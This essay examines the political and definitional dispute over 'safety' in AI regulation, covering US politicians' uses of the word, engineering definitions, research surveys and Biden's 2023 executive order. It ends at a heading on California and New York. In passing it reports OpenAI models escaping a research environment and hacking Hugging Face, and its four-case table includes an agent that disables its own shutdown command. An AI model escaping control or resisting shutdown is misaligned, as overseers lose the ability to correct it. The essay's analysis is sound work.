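# The political dispute over the word "safety" in AI regulation

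## What is the dispute over the word "safety"?

AI safety is the name that researchers, companies and governments give to work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Governments began to found institutes and issue rules in its name in 2023. Since then politicians, investors and campaigners, especially in the United States, have disagreed about how much the word "safety" covers and whether the people who use it are sincere. Some critics, mostly on the right, call the word a pretext for a different aim. Others, mostly on the left, think it benefits AI companies.

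Two American politicians have used the same definition of "safety" for opposite purposes. Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023, a day before she joined an international summit on AI safety. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) granted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity. She then described harms that feel existential to the people who suffer them, such as when a faulty algorithm costs a pensioner his health plan or biased facial recognition puts a young father in prison. She added that a flood of disinformation might be existential for democracy. She argued that AI safety therefore had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". A background note that the Office of the Vice President (2023) gave to reporters listed "Defining AI Safety" first among the goals of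 the speech.

Ten months later Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND, a research organisation that had advised the White House on AI policy, and quoted Harris's definition as evidence of a plan to control speech. He put "safety" in quotation marks and accused the administration of citing "the same amorphous 'harms'" that it had used to justify censoring social media (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Harris's examples did include disinformation, but most of them have little to do with political speech, and Cruz left those out.

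Harris proposed, and Cruz attacked, AI safety in the broad sense, meaning work to prevent or reduce any harm from AI, including bias, privacy loss and misinformation. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for work to prevent catastrophic harm such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control. Much of the dispute comes from people hearing one sense when a speaker intends the other.

### How the word entered politics

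The narrow sense of "safety" came first. According to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, from June 2024, the phrase "AI safety" came into use about a decade earlier among researchers who feared that an advanced AI might develop aims hostile to humanity. Ethics specialists then warned about biased algorithms in policing, lending and hiring. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies added "guardrails" to stop their chatbots from repeating the lies and abuse in their training data, and people called that safety too.

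The US and British governments both took up the word "safety" in one week in the autumn of 2023. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, whose title includes the words "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy". It directed federal agencies to take more than 100 specific actions, according to an earlier Cruz letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Two days later Vice President Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute, housed in the Commerce Department, as Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) reported. The institute has since dropped "safety" from its name. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a UK AI Safety Institute the same week and hosted the summit Harris had come for, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the summit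 the first of its kind and gives its purpose as the safe development of frontier AI.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and laws often identify such models by the computing power used to train them. The summit's joint statement, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), locates "particular safety risks" in these models and names deliberate misuse and loss of control as the main concerns. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it along with the European Union. It also affirms the importance of fairness, privacy and bias mitigation, but lists safety as a separate item beside them. On the same day that Harris used "safety" to cover every kind of AI harm, her own government agreed to a text that uses the word more narrowly.

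That vagueness was politically useful. Two weeks later, Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, observed in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023) that governing means uniting interest groups around something they share, and that "safe AI" could bring together people worried about extinction and people worried about housing discrimination. The executive order had something for both groups. But such a broad word also lets opponents choose the meaning they like least.

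Scholars of politics call this kind of choice framing, which means picking words that draw attention to some features of an issue and away from others. The political scientist Deborah Stone argues that defining a problem is already a political act because the definition steers attention. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, applies her point to the way governments rank the dangers of AI. The label can matter even when the policy stays the same. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of opinion in Germany and the United States, started from the expectation that Republicans would oppose AI content moderation aimed at reducing bias but would accept more of it in the name of safety, a word that suits conservative talk of security and protection. If that is right, anyone who wants Republican votes for a rule has a reason to call it a safety rule, and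 Republicans have a reason to examine that label closely.

The term "trust and safety" adds to the confusion. Internet companies use it for content moderation, the removal of abuse, fraud and falsehood from their platforms. This work is distinct from AI safety in the narrow sense and is done by different staff. *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in the months before the summit, noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting their trust and safety teams. Someone who has spent years fighting over content moderation may well take "AI safety" to mean more of the same, which is roughly what Cruz did in his letter to RAND.

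By mid-2024, the meaning of "safety" had split along party lines. Axios compared the word to "election integrity", which everyone supports but each side defines for itself. One trigger was image generators whose makers had tried so hard to avoid racial stereotypes that a request for America's founding fathers could produce an all-Black group portrait. Many on the right took this as proof that "safety" meant political correctness. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, tried to redefine safe AI as AI without such guardrails, trained to say what is true "even if those things are politically incorrect".

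The dispute has since divided less clearly by party. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major AI companies called for slower development, and Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Republicans were split on the question. President Trump attributed the warnings to "negative forces". Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said they had convinced him that development must slow down. Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, was investigating AI's "existential risk".

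### The four charges

Critics of AI regulation, and critics of the AI companies, make four separate charges against the word.

1. "Safety" is a pretext for controlling speech. Republican politicians make this charge, Cruz most persistently. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he wrote that the Biden administration's safety agenda was meant to allow rules for "policing speech considered objectionable by left-wing arbiters".

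2. "Safety" is a pretext for shielding large AI companies from competition. The usual term is regulatory capture, the use of regulation to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. The best-known accuser is David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He said in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported. Other critics fear for companies that favour open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt; Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reported their view that the safety push would sideline such firms.

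3. "Safety" serves the aims of donors or foreign governments. Cruz again leads. In July 2024 he asked federal agencies whether technology moguls and their money had helped to write Biden's AI policy, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Much of the suspicion falls on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways to do good, and whose donors are a major source of funds for AI safety work. The foreign half of the charge concerns Britain and the European Union. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) has Cruz asking the Justice Department for information on foreign political activity aimed at American AI rules. European governments, he wrote in the same letter, as FedScoop reported, "have now moved to regulate within the United States, too".

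4. "Safety" draws attention away from present harms, and so helps the companies. Researchers and campaigners on the left make this charge. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 complains that people who predict AI doom and people who promote AI are absorbed in a conversation with each other about the technology, while the workers it exploits and the people it injures drop out of view. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, makes a more pointed version in *What normal Americans, not AI companies, want for AI*. When OpenAI asks for regulation, she says, it asks for rules on future systems or on models above some threshold, which exempts everything it already sells.

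These charges don't divide along political lines as neatly as this list suggests. Cruz's letter to RAND combines the charges about speech, large companies and donors. People on the left who want more regulation than Sacks does are also often suspicious of the companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for thinking no regulation necessary, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the two companies spend money so fast that a slowdown might suit their finances, a motive Sacks does not dwell on.

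Some of the charges also conflict. Cruz complains that "safety" covers far too much, while West complains that the companies' version covers too little. Chen objects even to the broad version, because he expects it to turn arguments about surveillance and workers' power into a routine of audits and reporting forms, and he urges people who care about AI's present harms to resist the label. Cruz cites Chen's essay in a footnote as a source for Harris's definition. Not everyone on Chen's side of the argument wants to give up the word. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), modelled on Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars, argues that AI safety properly means dealing with present harms, especially to people who are already marginalised.

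Frontier AI developers mostly use "safety" in the narrow sense, to mean protection from misuse, loss of control and other catastrophic risks. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that sorts research papers by subject, adopts this definition because it now dominates the developers' safety frameworks, and files discrimination and privacy under "AI ethics". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue that the perceived conflict between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" affects how far people working on AI governance can trust one another and collaborate.

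### Three questions that run together

People on every side tend to argue at the same time about whether the risks are real, whether the speakers are sincere, and whether the proposed rules fit the risks. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Whether the risks are real depends on what AI systems can do and how they behave. When Axios surveyed the field in 2024, Yann LeCun, then a senior AI scientist at Meta, mocked the idea of urgent work on controlling superhuman AI when nobody had "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". His argument looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's own models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the incident and the partial training pause that followed. Sacks still thinks the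 fear is excessive, and said in September, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The break-out makes loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction, though it does not establish that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Even some of Anthropic's harsher critics largely accept that its fears are sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He also cited Liron Shapira, a safety commentator who agrees that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls the company hypocritical because it keeps building what it fears. Sacks's favourite retort is that companies which want to slow down should slow *themselves* down. This is a weak test of sincerity, since a company that stops alone may only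 hand the lead to a rival, and a frightened executive and a cynical one would both ask for a law that binds everybody. Amodei says that only a legal mandate can ensure universal compliance. He has also reported delaying work on Anthropic's next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, and a delay of that kind costs money.

Regulatory capture can happen even when everyone is sincere. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how lawmakers respond to an understandable public worry about safety, know little about the technology, and turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. But a rule that a company backs for selfish reasons may still be a good rule.

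The dispute is most concrete when it concerns specific rules. In November 2026 Amodei proposed independent audits, evaluators working inside the AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a new model to help develop the next one. Sacks objected that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that small developers cannot. Amodei had already given a general answer in August, saying that it "depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" and that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Kahn sides with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them.

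As VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their guardrails. Exempting more small developers from a law weakens the charge of regulatory capture against it, but also leaves more of that risk unaddressed. People who agree that the danger is real can still disagree about such trade-offs. By Basu's account, the proposals before Congress in September ranged from a plan by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them, to one by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence outright, with up to 20 years in prison for violators.

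## What does "safety" mean to engineers and AI researchers?

Any safety rule has to settle which harms count and how much risk is too much. Engineers had working answers to both questions long before AI became a political subject. AI researchers have kept some of those answers but disagree about what should replace the rest.

### Safety science

In safety science, an engineering discipline, safety means "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". That definition comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, in which the international standards bodies ISO and the IEC set out the field's basic vocabulary. *Safety aspects* defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a rare disaster and a frequent minor injury can both be serious risks.

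A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context because of "the current values of society", so the technical definition includes a value judgment. An engineer can estimate how often a lift cable will snap and how many people the fall would injure, but cannot measure how many such accidents a society should tolerate. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* likewise specifies no acceptable level of risk, but requires AI providers to set criteria for it.

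ISO and the IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which no product can be. They advise writers of standards to name the objective instead, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet" and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one. According to the entry for *safety* in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, the word's meaning can change gradually or completely when it is combined with another word, as in "safety belt".

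Engineers have also added to their own list of harms. The first edition of the guide (ISO/IEC, 1990) defined harm as physical injury or damage to health or property. The second edition, *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 1999), extended the guide's scope to the environment.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) carried this meaning over to AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes a safe AI system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. It lists security, privacy and fairness beside safety as separate qualities of a trustworthy system. NIST still recognizes the harms it leaves out of "safe", since its definition of risk includes harm to groups, communities and society, but it uses other names for them. In the same year, Harris put them all under "safety" in London.

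Many safety scientists hold that safety is a property of a whole system, not of any one component. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applies this to AI. He argues that nobody can build safety into a model alone, because the software around it, its users and the organisation that deploys it can also contribute to an accident. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes a related complaint about alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. A system can do exactly what its designers wanted and still hurt people, so developers who treat alignment as the whole of safety can neglect the separate job of looking for hazards.

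Some people who draw on engineering oppose even the tolerable-risk definition. *Unsafe at any AUC* defines the goal of safety analysis as eliminating losses in every foreseen state of a system, and classifies keeping their probability below some limit as risk management instead. That standard is much stricter, and a general-purpose chatbot with millions of unforeseen uses could hardly meet it.

### Concept creep

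In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Laura Fearnley and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York examine how far talk about AI has moved from the safety-science definition. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. His example of bullying shows the two directions in which a concept can spread. In the 1970s the word meant intentional, repeated aggression between children, aimed at someone weaker. Its meaning then crept vertically to include milder acts, such as unintended or one-off ones, and horizontally to include new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or abusing somebody online.

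Fearnley and Habli think the meaning of "safety" has expanded both vertically, to less severe harms, and horizontally, to new kinds of harm. Vertically, it has expanded from severe psychological injury to everyday wellbeing. Engineers have long worried about crowded cockpit displays overloading pilots' attention. AI researchers now also worry about users who grow anxious or dependent on a chatbot, and some want safety tests to cover offensive language and sexual content. Horizontally, the word now also covers systemic injustice, such as hiring algorithms that disadvantage a racial group or propaganda that weakens democratic institutions. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for instance, counted biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety.

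The other horizontal addition Fearnley and Habli identify is existential risk. If they are right, the narrow sense of "AI safety" is also stretched, and people who accuse Harris of inflating the word are often defending a meaning that older engineers would find unfamiliar too. Their argument is only partly convincing, because any engineer would count a catastrophe that kills people as harm to human health, however many it kills. Their stronger point is that existential risk also includes humanity's loss of control over its own future, which could happen without a single death. Engineers also have no record of past accidents from which to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe, as they do for aircraft accidents.

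They decline to say whether the creep is good or bad overall, but they describe its effects. A wider concept encourages risk managers to look at how different harms interact. It could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry began using them more than sixty years ago, mostly for physical dangers. If developers can no longer assume that everyone takes "safety" to mean protection from physical danger, they have to specify which harms the argument covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

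Defining safety broadly leads to overload and quarrelling. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained after the Bletchley summit that its declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". His reading is debatable, because the declaration keeps safety separate from fairness and privacy. But his underlying worry is practical, since a team told to protect every value has no way to decide what to do first. Fearnley and Habli add that blurred definitions make safetywashing easier, and they want researchers and policymakers to state which meaning they are using.

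Their evidence is a set of examples of broad usage, with no count of how usage changed over time, and their baseline comes from a different profession. Some of what looks like one concept spreading may be several groups using the same word for different things from the start.

### The case for a broad definition

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding of Stanford and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University–Newark defend the broad sense, which they call the Safety Conception. On this view, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare it with two rival views. The Catastrophic Conception, which is close to the narrow sense, limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as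 a branch of safety engineering, defined by that profession's methods.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many AI safety researchers would probably agree with the Safety Conception if asked, but doubt that they act on it. They explain the mismatch using the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, and its operative concept, which actually determines how they use the word. Wikipedia's article on AI safety defines the field as the prevention of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risk. Researchers who profess the broad definition still tend to treat work on bias or privacy as marginal.

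An official can sincerely announce that safety covers every harm, then hire people who work only on bioweapons and loss of control. An outsider who compares the two might suspect a trick, when the official has merely applied a narrower concept of safety than the one they announced.

The philosophers judge each definition by whether it explains what unites the field and whether it would help reduce harm. On the first test, they argue that harms usually treated as separate often share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained such things. Methods for inspecting a model's inner workings, or for making it resist hostile inputs, can also help prevent either kind of harm. The Engineering Conception does badly on this test because it excludes work most people in the field consider central, such as philosophical arguments about whether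 intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

For their second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The community that follows the Safety Conception ranks projects only by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The other two rule out some useful projects and experts in advance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority under the broad definition. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not.

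The common-cause argument is the better of the two, though it doesn't apply to every pair of harms. Hate speech and bomb instructions may both come from training text, but a hiring tool that learned from biased records has little in common with a model that resists shutdown. The argument from three communities is persuasive largely because of how it is set up, since a community that ranks projects by expected harm reduction will obviously do well at reducing harm. Real funders and legislators work under political pressure, and a project's label can change what they are willing to support.

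### What researchers work on

Both camps appeal to what AI safety researchers work on, and two studies have tried to measure it. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed papers. They searched two large databases for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and closed the search on 1 November 2023. The search produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk.

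The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, the messy or unusual data that can make systems go wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as agents tampering with their own reward signal or resisting correction, and included the few papers on existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is mostly a continuation of ordinary technological safety. They argue that equating it with existential risk shuts out researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and encourages people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures in general.

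Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method favours this result. Much of the research on catastrophic risk appears in preprints, company publications and online forums such as LessWrong, and they acknowledge that their review left most of it out. Searching for "robust" also brought in a lot of general reliability research, although the screening removed papers that gave no safety motive. The breadth they found also mostly differs from what Harris wanted. Papers on noisy data and hostile inputs show that the field covers more than existential risk, but they don't show that disinformation or discrimination was ever central to it.

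In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. Among co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two communities.

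Roytburg and Miller trace the safety side to philosophers of existential risk such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the ethics side to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. So a separate community with its own history largely studies the harms that the broad sense of "safety" adds. The split is less sharp among individual researchers. About half of the authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both fields.

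### Safety and security

Lin, Sun and Shroff, three computer scientists at Ohio State University, distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. Their 2025 paper, *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attack.

They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and Bob repeats the calculation to check for changes. This catches accidental errors, but an eavesdropper, Eve, can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Because accidents and attacks require different defenses, a system can handle one well and the other badly. For example, a self-driving car might drive safely but be vulnerable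 to hacking.

Safety and security also overlap. An attacker who takes over a car and causes a crash turns a security failure into a safety failure. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act for their users, adopts the definitions Lin and colleagues proposed, but much official usage doesn't follow them. The International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments in 2025, counts malicious use as a safety risk, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise covers both misuse and malfunction.

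Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that safety depends on what risk a society will tolerate, and that it concerns the whole system, including the people who use it. Security depends on a policy that the owner writes, and it usually protects the boundary around one component. For example, locking a gun in a box makes the gun secure, but keeping a society safe from shootings depends on laws, training and habits. By this standard, the "frontier safety frameworks" of AI companies are mostly about security. In these documents, a company names dangerous capabilities and promises safeguards for any model that reaches them. The company sets the thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough.

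Lin and colleagues would say that a framework guarding against a model deceiving its own developer concerns safety, because their test is intent and no human attacker is involved. Singhal would say it concerns security, because the model has crossed a line that its owner drew. His more important point is that the developer decides how much risk is tolerable in these frameworks, whereas the engineers' definition leaves that decision to society's values.

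### The argument over widening the word

The broad meaning had prominent advocates before Harris took it up. In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions about AI. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They warned that unchecked digital technology helps people pursue power and profit at the expense of democracy, social justice and human rights, and said nobody could call advanced AI safe without addressing those dangers too. That November, Lazar helped organise a Stanford meeting of safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*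 (2024).

Lazar and Nelson combine two independent proposals. The first, which Dobbe and other safety scientists also recommend, is to look for the causes of harm in whole systems. The second is to count more kinds of outcomes as harm. An engineer could accept the first and reject the second, for example by studying how users, companies and laboratories might together let a pathogen escape, but counting only the resulting deaths as harm.

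Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, attacked the longer list in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024). He compared AI safety with the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that protects people from physical harm at work. He asked readers to imagine OSHA also preventing workplace discrimination, retraining laid-off workers, checking the safety of products and cutting carbon emissions, and argued that no single body could do all of that well. The comparison is a good argument for dividing the work but a weaker one about the word, because a government could call the whole field "AI safety" and still give bioweapons and hiring bias to different agencies.

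Albergotti also argued that grouping the problems together would expose all of them to a political fight over a few. Someone who had attended a discussion among White House AI advisers told him of a fear that "safety" would become synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI". In a letter to RAND six months later, Cruz treated Harris's broad definition in much that way. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, by contrast, predict that a narrow meaning provokes resistance from people who think extinction is far-fetched. Both predictions could be right, since they concern different audiences.

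Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, advised naming the specific problem, much as the standards bodies do: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

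Yudkowsky, a founder of the narrow tradition, went further. He noted that most people who work on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and guessed that they were broadening the word "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund and a frequent critic of content moderation, likewise saw a "purposeful confusion of terms" that benefited people concerned with diversity. Both were alleging that the broader meaning was a pretext, though Yudkowsky offered this as a guess and gave no evidence of anybody's intentions. His worry about the effect is better supported, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who argue openly for the broad definition, expect work on catastrophe to lose its automatic priority.

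Nelson replied that nobody had broadened the term. She said academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always understood safe algorithms broadly, and that the British government was trying to narrow the meaning. Albergotti's history, like the one Axios gave, starts with a small group worried about catastrophe. He added that people who studied bias or surveillance had until recently seen themselves as working in separate fields. Research mostly supports him on the phrase "AI safety." Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the term, and Roytburg and Miller find two communities with separate origins. Nelson is right that research on harms such as bias and surveillance is not new, and catastrophe was never the term's only meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set much of the field's technical agenda, was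 about accidents from badly designed real-world systems, and such accidents need not be catastrophic.

### Four cases

The table shows whether preventing the harm counts as safety in each of four cases: a chatbot refuses to write a joke about a religious group, a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, another chatbot helps a user make a biological weapon, and an AI agent disables the command that would have switched it off. In the first case, the harm is whatever the refusal was supposed to prevent.

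| Case | Safety science | Narrow sense | Broad sense | Divided by intent (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused joke | No, offence is not an injury | No | Only if the joke would do harm | Safety, on the same condition |
| Biased hiring tool | No, by the traditional list of harms | No | Yes | Safety, if nobody intended the bias |
| Help with a bioweapon | Yes, if the misuse is foreseeable | Yes | Yes | Security if the user defeats the safeguards, otherwise unclear |
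| Model that resists shutdown | Yes, if it endangers health, property or the environment | Yes, as a step towards loss of control | Yes | Safety, since the model's own goals are at fault |

Engineers and AI researchers come closest to agreeing about bioweapons. ISO/IEC tell designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses that the supplier did not intend but could readily predict, and requests for a pathogen are now easy to predict. It remains unclear whether safety or security specialists should deal with them. If the user has to trick the model into answering, that is an attack and therefore a security matter. If the model answers without being tricked, there has been no attack, and each field could reasonably leave the problem to the other.

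People from the same engineering tradition can disagree about whether a model that resists shutdown is a safety problem. Fearnley and Habli list loss of control to a superintelligent AI as an example of creep, but NIST includes the ability to shut down or modify a misbehaving system among its practical approaches to safety. An engineer who has fitted an emergency stop to a factory robot would be familiar with the need for one that works.

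Whether a harm counts as a safety problem does not determine how much it matters. A woman who loses a job because of a biased hiring tool has been wronged, whether or not an engineer would call the tool unsafe. NIST would classify the case as a fairness problem, and discrimination law can address it as one.

The joke is the hard case, and most of the political trouble comes from cases like it. Under the broad sense, the answer depends on whether the joke would do harm, but people disagree about that along political lines, and the definition can't resolve their disagreement. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe in a footnote that safety research generally assumes an outcome is harmful and studies how to prevent it. Work that questions whether the outcome is harmful often falls outside the field. This isn't a problem for bioweapons, but for jokes and political claims it means that the most contested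 decision is made before the safety work starts, and a critic like Cruz can fairly ask who made it.

A broad meaning of "safety" gives critics material for the charge that the word is a pretext. If it covers both pathogens and jokes, an official could win support for a safety agency by talking about pathogens and then use the agency to regulate jokes. But the charge is about hidden aims, and the breadth of a word can't prove that anyone has them.

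Several people who favour the broad meaning have been open about what they want from it. Lazar and Nelson named social justice and democracy in *Science*, and Harris raised disinformation as a concern in a public speech. A reader may still think these are the wrong goals for a safety agency.

The meaning of "safety" can also broaden for innocent reasons. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change partly to the technology, because chatbots and recommendation algorithms can do kinds of harm that a lathe or a power station cannot. They also accept that political actors sometimes widen a concept on purpose to make a problem seem more serious. Either process would produce the same broad meaning, so telling them apart takes evidence about particular people and rules. A narrow definition doesn't prevent suspicion either. Sacks accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators, and the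 fears he means are mostly about catastrophe.

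## What do laws written in the name of AI safety require?

Officials can use only the powers that a law's text gives them, even though legislators may have aims they don't disclose. A law that defines its harms as mass death and billion-dollar damage would be hard to use to police jokes. The texts that American and European governments have written since 2023 differ a good deal in how they define harm. Some of the broadest also put "safety" and their other aims under separate headings.

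### Biden's executive order

President Biden's order of October 2023 covers far more than safety. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) sets out eight guiding principles. The first is that AI "must be safe and secure", and others concern competition, workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Section 4 puts the first principle into practice.

The safety section of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed one main duty on private companies. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models" under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to describe their training plans and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.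 Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a measure of the computing power used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a large, general one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. All three belong to AI safety in the narrow sense. Section 4 required companies to report but gave officials no power to stop them from training or releasing a model.

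Much of the rest of section 4 deals with the same dangers. For example, agencies that fund life-science research had to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. But parts of the section could also apply to other harms. The order's definition of red-teaming includes searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so the results companies reported could in principle have covered bias. Before NIST issued its testing guidance, companies had to report on a shorter list of topics: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication, and "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events", a phrase vague enough to include propaganda.

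Section 4 also required the Commerce Department to study ways of labelling and detecting AI-generated content, though the labelling guidance that followed was to cover the government's own material. It also required NIST to write a companion for generative AI to its existing guide on managing risk. The profile that NIST published in July 2024 lists twelve risks, which include biological and chemical weapons but also hateful content, harmful bias, "information integrity" and environmental impacts. The profile was voluntary, but it is the clearest case of an instruction written mostly in the narrow sense of safety leading to a document that uses the broad sense.

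The order stated its wider aims explicitly outside section 4. Its opening paragraph named fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI, and its fourth principle tied AI policy to the administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". Section 7 called for guidance on discrimination in federal contractors' hiring and in tenant screening. Part of section 5 promoted using AI to strengthen the electricity grid and prepare for climate change. Lawyers writing for Lawfare, a website on national security law, listed safety testing, civil rights and the labour market among the order's subjects.

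As critics say, the order as a whole joined safety to a progressive social programme, but Biden's staff put most of that programme under separate headings.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code. Days later he told his advisers to review every policy and regulation agencies had adopted under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

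### California and New York

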